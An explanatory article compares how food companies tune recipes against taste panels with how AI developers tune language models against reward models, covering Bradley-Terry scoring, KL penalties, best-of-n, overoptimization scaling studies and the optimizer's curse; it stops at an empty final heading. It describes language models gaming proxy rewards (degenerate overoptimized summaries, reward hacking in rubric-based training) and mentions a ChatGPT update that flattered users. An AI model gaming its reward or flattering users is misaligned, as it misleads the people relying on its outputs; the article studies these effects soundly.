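# How product tuning against taste panels anticipates reward model overoptimization

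## How are products tuned with panels, and AI models with raters?

Food and consumer goods companies tune their products with panels. They give samples to a group of people, change the recipe based on the responses, and test again until the ratings stop rising. Developers of AI chatbots do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Both use few raters compared with the eventual users, and the raters judge quickly, after a sip of a drink or one answer on a screen. A product or model can therefore get top ratings and still disappoint in use. AI researchers call it overoptimization when developers keep raising a measured score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Product testers had worked for decades with panels that were small, inconsistent and prone to fatigue before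 anyone trained a chatbot, so AI developers may be able to learn from their records.

### Two kinds of panel

A yoghurt company uses a trained panel to find out what its yoghurt is like, and a consumer panel to find out whether people like it. The trained panel is a small group that the company screens and teaches to measure attributes such as sweetness on a shared scale. The consumer panel is a larger group of untrained buyers who say how much they like a product or which of two they prefer.

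*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021), a review of how companies check their tasters, cites an international guideline that a company wanting ten trained tasters at every session should recruit 40 candidates and select 20. The review treats the panel as a measuring instrument whose members must give the same product the same score on repeated tastings, agree with one another and tell similar samples apart. Consumer tests don't require these skills. According to *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs*, they usually involve more than 100 untrained people, screened only for whether they use the product.

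Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, sorted taste panels into four types. Three used a few practised judges, either to detect small differences, to check a factory's products against its standards or to grade quality. The fourth, the consumer panel, was large and untrained, and Bradley required it to represent the market.

Companies keep trained and consumer panels separate because training makes people poor judges of liking. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, explain that trained assessors learn to set aside their own preferences and apply specific criteria, and that a panel of about ten people could not represent a market anyway. This frustrates managers, who often want to know which version is best. A trained panel cannot tell them, so *Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* calls for a consumer test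 before any launch.

The consensus against asking trained assessors what they like still holds, but the opposite rule, that consumers cannot measure attributes, has weakened. In one experiment that Ares and Varela describe, most consumers could not individually distinguish the texture of vanilla milk desserts using a scale, but the whole group's average scores showed the same differences that trained assessors found.

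### Liking scores and paired choices

Consumer panels mostly answer on a nine-point scale, on which 1 means "dislike extremely", 5 is neutral and 9 means "like extremely". The company averages these ratings, called liking scores, for each recipe. Anyone can use the scale without instruction. The scale has well-known weaknesses. *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products*, a systematic review, reports that people avoid the end points, that scores can bunch near the top, and that the method is most reliable with 60 or more people. Testers also routinely convert the words to numbers, although *The 9-point hedonic scale and hedonic ranking in food science* (2014) states that word and number scales are not interchangeable.

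A sample's score also depends on the other samples served with it. Bradley quoted two food technologists, Harrison and Elder, who called the numerical scale a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when a better third sample was added. Their remedy was to include at least two fixed reference samples.

In a paired preference test, each person tries two samples and names the better one without scoring either. Some tests also allow "no preference" as an answer. The format is practical because people judge tastes and smells more easily when they face few samples at a time, and fatigue then does less harm, according to *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982). But a choice doesn't show how much anyone liked either sample, as *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* points out, so a recipe can win even when both are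 bad.

ASTM, a standards organization, covers both measures in its guide to unbranded tests of two samples. The guide limits such tests to what the senses pick up and leaves out brand, price, packaging and emotional or cultural responses.

### Finding the best recipe

To optimize a recipe, a company varies the amounts of its ingredients and fits a curve relating those amounts to how much tasters like the product. Statisticians call this the response surface method, because with two or more ingredients the curve becomes a surface.

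An invented example shows the steps. A company makes a drink with 4, 8, 12 and 16 percent sugar, and its consumer panel returns mean liking scores of 3.4, 6.6, 6.6 and 3.4. One parabola passes through all four points:

liking = 7.0 − 0.1(s − 10)²

where s is the percentage of sugar. The squared term vanishes at s = 10, so the curve peaks there at 7.0, and the company makes the drink with 10 percent sugar.

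Nobody on the panel has tasted that drink, so the 7.0 is only a prediction of how the panel would have rated it. The fitted curve is already a model of the raters, and the company has optimized against that model. Such a model is accurate only near the recipes that people tried. For example, at 20 percent sugar the formula gives a liking of −3 on a scale that starts at 1.

Real scores scatter, and real recipes have more than one ingredient. Drewnowski, Shrager and colleagues (1989), in *Sugar and Fat*, ran an academic study that follows the same steps. They gave 25 students 20 mixtures: five dairy bases, from skim milk to heavy cream with added oil, each with 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent sugar. The students held 10 ml of each in the mouth, rated its pleasantness on a nine-point scale and spat it out. For each student the researchers then fitted

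H = a₀ + a₁ log S + a₂ log F + a₃ (log S)² + a₄ (log F)² + a₅ (log S)(log F)

where H is the pleasantness rating, S the sugar and F the fat. The squared terms let liking rise and then fall, and the last term lets the best amount of sugar depend on the amount of fat.

The predicted optimum averaged 13 percent sugar and 20 percent fat, a composition that none of the 20 mixtures had. The students gave their highest ratings to a mixture with about 12 percent fat and 5 to 10 percent sugar. Three months later, 21 of the students rated sweetened cheese spreads on white bread, and the predicted optimum for fat rose to 35 percent. A surface fitted to one food poorly predicted the best fat content of another, even with the same people rating both.

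### Turning choices into scores

Paired choices come as wins and losses, and a company that wants to fit a curve needs scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual solution in 1952, and Bradley's 1953 paper recommended it to food technologists. Every item i gets a positive rating πᵢ, and the model assumes that

P(people choose i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The statistician then looks for the ratings that make the observed choices most probable. Bradley's 1982 chapter works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of their 140 comparisons. The fitted ratings for versions 1 to 4 are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. For version 2 against version 1, the formula gives 0.519 / (0.519 + 0.108), or 83 percent, close to the 80 percent observed. No taster compared version 3 with version 4, but the formula still gives version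 3 about a 62 percent chance of winning.

In Bradley's long experience, the model usually fitted food and consumer data well. When it failed, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This matters for optimization, which tends to produce items unlike those people first compared.

A single rating per item can also hide disagreement. In Bradley and Terry's own example, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each pair five times. One judge chose pork from the first diet once in ten comparisons, and the other chose it seven times in ten. Pooling their choices gave the three diets 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20, which makes the roasts look much alike, although neither judge found them so.

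### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with the same kind of data. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they use people's choices as a stand-in. They can reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, but there is no such check for tone, clarity or tact. Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects in 2025 that preference tuning remained central to current models, although reasoning drew most of the attention.

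First, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* shows that the rating forms differ. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale with no tie option for its early models, while other forms allow "about the same". Most developers then reduce each judgement to one chosen and one rejected answer.

Next, developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). They adjust it until its scores fit the raters' choices under the formula

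P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with r in place of log π. In the taste test, log 0.519 − log 0.108 is 1.57, and σ(1.57) is again 83 percent. The taste test produced one score for each of four products, whereas a reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no rater has seen. It therefore serves as both the Bradley-Terry ratings and the response surface.

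The next step is optimization. As OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes it (quoted in Willison, 2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them according to reward signals, and they update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. If a reward model supplies the ratings, this process can cover far more answers than people could read. A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. The developer has it produce n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

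Finally, developers limit how far the model may move. They measure the movement with KL divergence, which compares the tuned model's probabilities with those of the model it started from:

KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Here p₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, p(y) is the new one, and the sum runs over all answers. If a model used to give answers A and B equally often and now gives A 90 percent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, about 0.37. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero. Training then maximizes

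average reward − β × KL

where the developer chooses β. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. With β = 1 the best tuned model gives A 73 percent of the time, and with β = 0.25 it does so 98 percent of the time. A small β thus means a great deal of trust in the reward model. The penalty resembles a company's decision to keep a new recipe close to the one it already sells.

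### Proxy score, true value and overoptimization

A taste panel's mean score and a reward model's output are both proxy scores, which are measured scores that someone optimizes. A proxy score stands for a true value, such as lasting satisfaction with a drink or a correct and useful answer. Product testers have long known that the proxy score and the true value can differ. *Principles Consumer Products Testing*, written for the consumer goods trade, warns that a test is not equivalent to a sale, because people in a test don't spend their own money.

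Suppose people who have the invented drink for a month prefer it less sweet than people who take one sip, and their liking at s percent sugar is 6.8 − 0.1(s − 8)². The company starts at 4 percent sugar, where the proxy score is 3.4 and the true value is 5.2. At 8 percent, these have risen to 6.6 and 6.8. The panel's score is still climbing, so the company continues to 10 percent, where the proxy score reaches 7.0 but the true value drops to 6.4. The increase from 8 to 10 percent is overoptimization, which is hard to notice from the proxy score alone because the panel was a good guide up to 8 percent.

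Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes this from overfitting, the more familiar fault in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the proxy score even on new prompts, but that score was never quite the right target. Similarly, the company could test its 10 percent drink on a thousand new sippers and get 7.0 again.

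The parts of the two processes correspond as follows.

| Part | Product | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Recipe | Probabilities of different answers |
| Who judges | Consumer panel | Paid raters or users |
| What they record | Liking score or paired choice | Usually a choice between two answers |
| Model of the judges | Fitted liking curve | Reward model |
| Proxy score | Panel mean or predicted liking | Reward model's output |
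| Optimization | Make the recipe at the peak | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n |
| Limit on movement | Stay near tested recipes | Penalty on KL divergence |
| True value | Lasting satisfaction | Correct and useful answer |

The match in the second row is the least exact, because paid AI raters fall somewhere between the two kinds of panel. They say which answer is better, as consumers do, but they often work from detailed instructions. A sensory scientist would regard this as mixing two tests that should be separate. Lambert's lecture mentions the pages of guidance that OpenAI gave its raters in 2022 on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, but leaves open whether raters follow such instructions or their own values. Users who rate answers during their own work are closer to a consumer panel.

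### Who has drawn the comparison

Recipe testing and reward modelling share a statistical method, the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. In his lecture, Lambert calls it the backbone of reward modelling, and the manual for Genstat, a statistics program from VSNi, still lists the search for preferred recipes as a use for the model. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues used it to rank over 100 AI models from more than 1.5 million votes by users of a public website, who compare the answers of two chatbots. Lambert, in Interconnects, introduced that website as a "side-by-side blind taste test" for language models.

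A Hacker News post from spring 2025 draws the analogy more fully and includes the failure. In it, zaptrem, a developer of generative music models, asked whether AI developers were repeating the mistake of New Coke, the 1985 cola that won sip tests but failed with the public. Zaptrem argued that raters choose the better of two answers in a single isolated step, and that models tuned on those choices please people at first and then become tiresome. The examples were a ChatGPT update that flattered users, image models whose pictures all resemble Pixar films, and music models that always sound like recent hit songs. The post received two points and a short exchange of comments, in which one reader found the metaphor convoluted but the idea behind it important.

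The post gives examples but no measurements, so its argument is an analogy that has yet to be tested. The shared formula doesn't show that products and AI models fail in the same way either. Ernst Zermelo proposed the same formula for chess tournaments in 1929, and its use there doesn't imply that chess players fail in that way too. A test would need cases, for both products and AI models, in which someone measured the true value separately from the proxy score and could see whether the true value fell while the score rose.

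## What happens when an AI model is optimized too hard against predicted ratings?

Researchers have tested the effects of overoptimization by tuning an AI model against a proxy score and measuring the true value separately. The true value usually rises at first and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

In an early test with human raters, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They fitted a reward model to about 47,000 human choices between summaries and tuned several models against it, some lightly and some hard. Raters then compared each model's summaries with those the posters had written.

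Light tuning against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier tuning, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. An overoptimized model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Every published sample from that model contains the phrase "negatively effecting", and most end in a plea such as "pls halp".

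### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve with human raters is expensive because each point needs many new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the raters with a large reward model called the gold model. In their experiment, the gold model's score is the true value by definition, and it can be computed for any answer at almost no cost.

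The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it marked the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the other 10,000 for checking. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. Nearly all the reinforcement learning runs left out the KL penalty, so the model was not penalized for moving away from its starting point.

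The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 candidates and an answer about a tornado highest among 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 for the first answer to 0.90 for the second, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for a single question are erratic like this, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

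With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined less. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) began with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not.

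Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will score longer answers higher even where extra length no longer helps. Stiennon's reward model had a similar bias toward length. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. The fitted sugar curve fails in the same way at 20 percent sugar. Picking the top score also adds a separate error, which is explained in the next section.

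### The fitted curves

To describe the rise and fall, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL. With R as the gain in gold score over the starting model, they found

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to each proxy's results, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. A high α means a fast early gain, and a high β means an early decline.

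The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², so the slope is α − 2βd and the peak lies at

d = α/2β

where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At twice this distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

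d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β exp(α/β − 1). This curve falls more slowly, and the gain runs out at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance.

The researchers chose both formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results up to n = 1,000 and then found predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold for very light tuning.

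### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n changes which answers users see, so it has a KL divergence even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose the proxy never gives two answers the same score, and let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 candidates must all score lower and any of the n could be the winner. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

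KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 for n = 16 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 for n = 1,000. Using about sixty times as many candidates roughly triples it.

For a hypothetical proxy with α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 candidates to reach.

| Candidates (n) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
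| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.14 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

The first 16 candidates bring 90 percent of the possible gain.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when the model rarely produces the same answer twice, as with long texts.

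Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 can be far too much for best-of-n but harmless for reinforcement learning. The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

### Tuning without a separate reward model

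Many developers now skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on people's choices. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It rests on the fact that the model with the best balance of reward and KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β is again the penalty weight. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + a constant

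so the model's own probabilities contain a score for every answer. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model until it fits the choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods avoid overoptimization. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and each model's share of wins served as the true value.

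Under all three methods, the share of wins rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Models with a loose KL limit often peaked after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. IPO declined least, and its largest model barely or not at all. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these results aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

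A small example from the same paper shows how the decline can happen without a reward model to exploit. Suppose a model can give three answers, and the data contain one choice of A over B and one of B over A. DPO fits these choices equally well whether the model gives A and B half the time each or always gives C, which nobody has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move a model towards unrated ones without fitting the data any worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among models of the same size, those that predicted people's choices more accurately did not write better summaries.

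Optimizing against a flawed proxy does not always make the results worse, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n picks the best one at any n. Likewise, a taste panel that scores every drink one point too high will still find the best drink. Errors do harm when they favour particular answers, because optimization selects for those answers.

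### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not fit a clean formula to the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. They treat the true scores of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget K, the largest average KL divergence allowed. Whatever method the developer uses, the gain in true value over the starting model is at most

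σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The quantity p is the probability that a given answer suits a given prompt. Knowing which of two poems raters preferred is little help in judging which of two tax explanations is better, so only some comparisons help with any one prompt. If p = 1, every answer raters have compared is a candidate for every prompt, but if p = 0.01, a thousand comparisons are only as useful as ten would be at p = 1.

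The proof sets two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. A model with no information about true scores gets the average score. Moving its probabilities by a KL divergence of K can raise that score by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt. The data give no information about answers that raters didn't compare, so the expected score of those answers is the average. At best, a method finds the top answer among those compared, and the expected top score among N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer. This bound grows slowly with N because high scores quickly become rare. About one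 draw in 740 lies more than 3σ above the average, one in 32,000 more than 4σ, and one in 3.5 million more than 5σ.

A developer can get fairly close to this ceiling by comparing every pair in a small set of answers, which ranks the whole set. The table assumes p = 1, error-free choices and a KL budget large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons (M) | KL budget at which the ceiling levels off | Ceiling on the gain | Answers that M comparisons can fully rank | Average gain from the best of those |
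|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ | 44 | 2.2σ |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ | 141 | 2.6σ |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ | 447 | 3.0σ |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.4σ | 1,414 | 3.3σ |

Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain also grows in this way when choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model. They recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information from raters and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem predicts only that the gain stops growing, so a fall must have an additional cause, such as a proxy that scores unfamiliar answers too highly.

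### Testing the formula

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest training set had 600 comparisons, from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers for each prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

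For the smallest proxy, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M and 80 percent for a curve in √M. The gain therefore clearly grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. The exact form is less certain, because a curve in log M explained 99.0 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) only rises from 2.5 to 3.6, and over so short a range the two curves look almost the same. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels had no noise.

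When the researchers also added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the curve explained roughly 95 to 96 percent of the variation. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, although they did not train a language model that way.

These fits support the shape of the formula more than its height, since a and b were free to take any value. The true scores were also not quite normally distributed, as low scores spread out further than high ones in the four prompts that the paper examines. The peaks slightly overstate what a developer could achieve, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best n. A developer without a gold model would have to guess when to stop.

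### What this means for a small panel

M is the number of comparisons, so a panel of 100 people who each judge ten pairs provides M = 1,000. A million comparisons would raise the ceiling by only 38 percent. A small panel can therefore support much of the improvement that a very large one could, but less optimization. At p = 1, the small panel's ceiling levels off at a KL divergence of 7.6, compared with 14.5 for a million comparisons. Beyond that point, the developer cannot use the panel's choices to tell the remaining answers apart.

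Relevance matters as much as quantity because M enters the formula only through pM. With p = 0.01, a thousand comparisons have a ceiling of 2.5σ, and raising p to 1 would help exactly as much as collecting a hundred times as much data. This favours the yoghurt company, whose panel compares only yoghurts, over a chatbot developer, who has to spread the same number of comparisons over poems, computer code and medical questions.

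The ceiling also overstates what small panels can achieve, because it leaves out the difficulty of learning from their choices. In the 2022 experiment, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. Drewnowski's liking surface had only six coefficients, and 20 tastings per student were enough to fit it. A panel big enough to tune a recipe with two ingredients may be far too small to train a reward model. The formula also assumes that every choice reflects the true value, with at most random error, but more comparisons would not correct a panel whose tastes differ from the market's.

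### The gold model is not a person

The main weakness of this evidence is that the "true value" in the experiments since 2020 is itself the output of a model. A gold model gives the same answer the same score every time, while human panels tire, drift and change their minds. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added does not reproduce these changes, because it was random and had no trend over time.

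A gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle about holes and water, the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 30,000 candidates was about potholes that damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge, at 0.48. Because the experiment treats the gold score as the true value, the pothole counted as the better answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when raters choose an answer that only appears to be right.

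People's ratings can be much less stable than a gold model's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. The paper suggests that raters may have no real preference about routine material such as greetings. If so, a proxy has no fixed true value to approximate for such material.

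One study from 2026 does use human ratings as the true value. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked with summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. In most of their tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the others' as the true value. They gradually gave more weight to the items with high proxy scores and tracked the average true value. For small movements, they derived

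gain ≈ A√KL + B · KL

With d = √KL, this is the same as the best-of-n formula, with A as α and −B as β. The researchers estimated A and B from 30 percent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For the summaries, at a KL divergence of 0.10, the average gain was 0.215 rating points and the average prediction error was 0.017, compared with 0.031 without the B term.

Human ratings therefore follow the expected curve at its start, but the study stops long before any fall would appear. Even choosing the better of two answers usually produces a KL divergence of about 0.19, nearly twice the study's limit. Choi and colleagues also caution that a negative B means the gain is levelling off and does not predict a collapse. They trained one language model as a further check, but a second reward model scored it, and the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would produce.

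Among these experiments, only the 2020 one had people judge both the rise and the fall. Cost is the main obstacle to using human judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls frequent human rating during training infeasible and uses an automated judge instead. Two of its authors checked that judge by hand at 24 points in training, and its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same scoring guide as the judge, so their check can't show whether ordinary users would have agreed.

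## Why does the best-scoring candidate tend to disappoint?

The highest of many scores is usually too high, even if every rater is careful and unbiased. A product's score depends partly on how good the product is and partly on luck, such as who happened to taste it. The top-scoring product has usually had good luck, which is unlikely to repeat in the next test.

Suppose a company makes ten equally good prototypes, each with a true mean liking of 6.5, and gives each one to a different group of 100 tasters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.8, a prototype's mean score has a standard error of 1.8/√100 = 0.18, which is its typical distance from the true value. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about

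6.5 + 1.54 × 0.18 = 6.78

and look 0.28 points better than it is. With 27 prototypes the multiplier rises to 2.0, and the winner looks 0.36 points too good. Halving either error would take 400 tasters per prototype. If the same 100 people taste every prototype, the error is usually smaller, because a generous taster raises all the scores together.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and calculated how it shrinks when the options really differ. The table applies their results to three prototypes, evenly spaced in true liking and each tasted by 100 people. The figures come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made most of the original figures too low.

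| True gap between neighbouring prototypes | Chance that the best one wins | Average excess in the winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All equally good | 0.15 |
| 0.18 | 73 percent | 0.10 |
| 0.36 | 92 percent | 0.04 |
| 0.54 | 98 percent | 0.01 |

The top scorer is still the best choice if these scores are all the company knows. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision can be sound even when the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. This kind of luck inflates the winner's score but doesn't make the winner worse than the other candidates, so it cannot explain the falling gold scores in the last section.

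### Correcting the winning score

A company can correct for luck by moving each score towards the average of all the prototypes. How far depends on how much of the variation between scores is real. Suppose the prototypes' true values have a variance of 0.04. The noise has a variance of 0.18², or about 0.032, so the real share is

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.032) ≈ 0.55

If the prototypes average 6.50 and the winner scores 6.91, the best estimate of its true liking is

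6.50 + 0.55 × (6.91 − 6.50) ≈ 6.73

The company should expect the winner to score about 0.18 points lower on a retest. The formula assumes true values and noise both follow normal distributions. The company doesn't know the variance of the true values in advance, but can estimate it by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. With only ten prototypes, that estimate is rough.

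When all the panels are the same size, the correction lowers the winner's score without changing the ranking. When panel sizes differ, it can also change the ranking. A prototype that scores 0.6 above average with 25 tasters has a noise variance of 0.13, so the correction multiplies its lead by only 0.24, which leaves 0.14. One that scores 0.4 above average with 100 tasters keeps a lead of 0.22, so it is the better choice.

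Correcting the winner's score does not always make it more accurate. In simulations for *Valuing Winners* (2026), that score overstated the winner's true value most when samples were small, scores were noisy and the options were nearly tied. When one option was clearly ahead, its uncorrected score often had a smaller error, because the corrections added variability.

### How much do winners lose in practice?

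Food companies rarely publish the scores of rejected recipes, so outsiders can seldom see how many prototypes a company screened or how far the winner fell on a retest. But PepsiCo reportedly devised 3,000 formulations before launching Crystal Pepsi, a clear cola, in 1992. If 3,000 equally good drinks each went to 100 tasters, the winner's average score would be about 0.6 points too high.

Crystal Pepsi took about 1 percent of US soft drink sales in its first year, and PepsiCo dropped it in late 1993. Its failure doesn't show that PepsiCo picked the recipe because of a lucky test score, because the novelty wore off and Coca-Cola launched a rival clear drink that one of its executives later described as deliberate sabotage. David Novak, who is credited with the idea for Crystal Pepsi, said in 2007 that he should have made sure it tasted good.

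Researchers have measured the effect more directly in AI, where it is easy to rescore a candidate. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 AI systems had scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the systems on each sample and recorded how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. After rescaling for sample size, they estimated that the top score of 79.2 percent, shared by two systems, was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

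Xu and colleagues also ran a close equivalent of a retest on 14 sets of tasks, using half of each set to choose a winner and the other half to score it again. The winner's first score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average, and their correction cut this error to 0.73 points. Scores from half a set are noisier than scores from a whole one, so the errors on full leaderboards should be smaller.

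Small tests overstate the winner's score much more than large ones do. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. They then measured accuracy on 600 other questions. When they used 16 questions to choose, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on the other 600. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

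These experiments also show how luck can lead to a worse product. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were better than the instructions they would have replaced. A company faces the same risk if it replaces its current recipe whenever a new one scores higher. With 100 separate tasters for each recipe, the difference between two mean scores has a standard error of 0.25 points. A new recipe that is truly 0.25 points worse will still score higher about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases it will look about 0.13 points better on average.

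If most changes are harmful, a new version should have to win by a margin. For a single candidate with independent noise, Hu and Tang give the margin as

−μe²/s²

where μ is the average true effect of a change, s² the variance of those effects and e² the noise variance of a comparison. If new recipes are on average 0.1 points worse than the current one, with s² = 0.04 and e² = 0.065, a new recipe should win by more than 0.16 points. In Hu and Tang's full experiments, however, stricter rules did not beat simply keeping the higher scorer. One possible reason is that the current version often had a lucky score too, and new versions had to beat it on the same questions.

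### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

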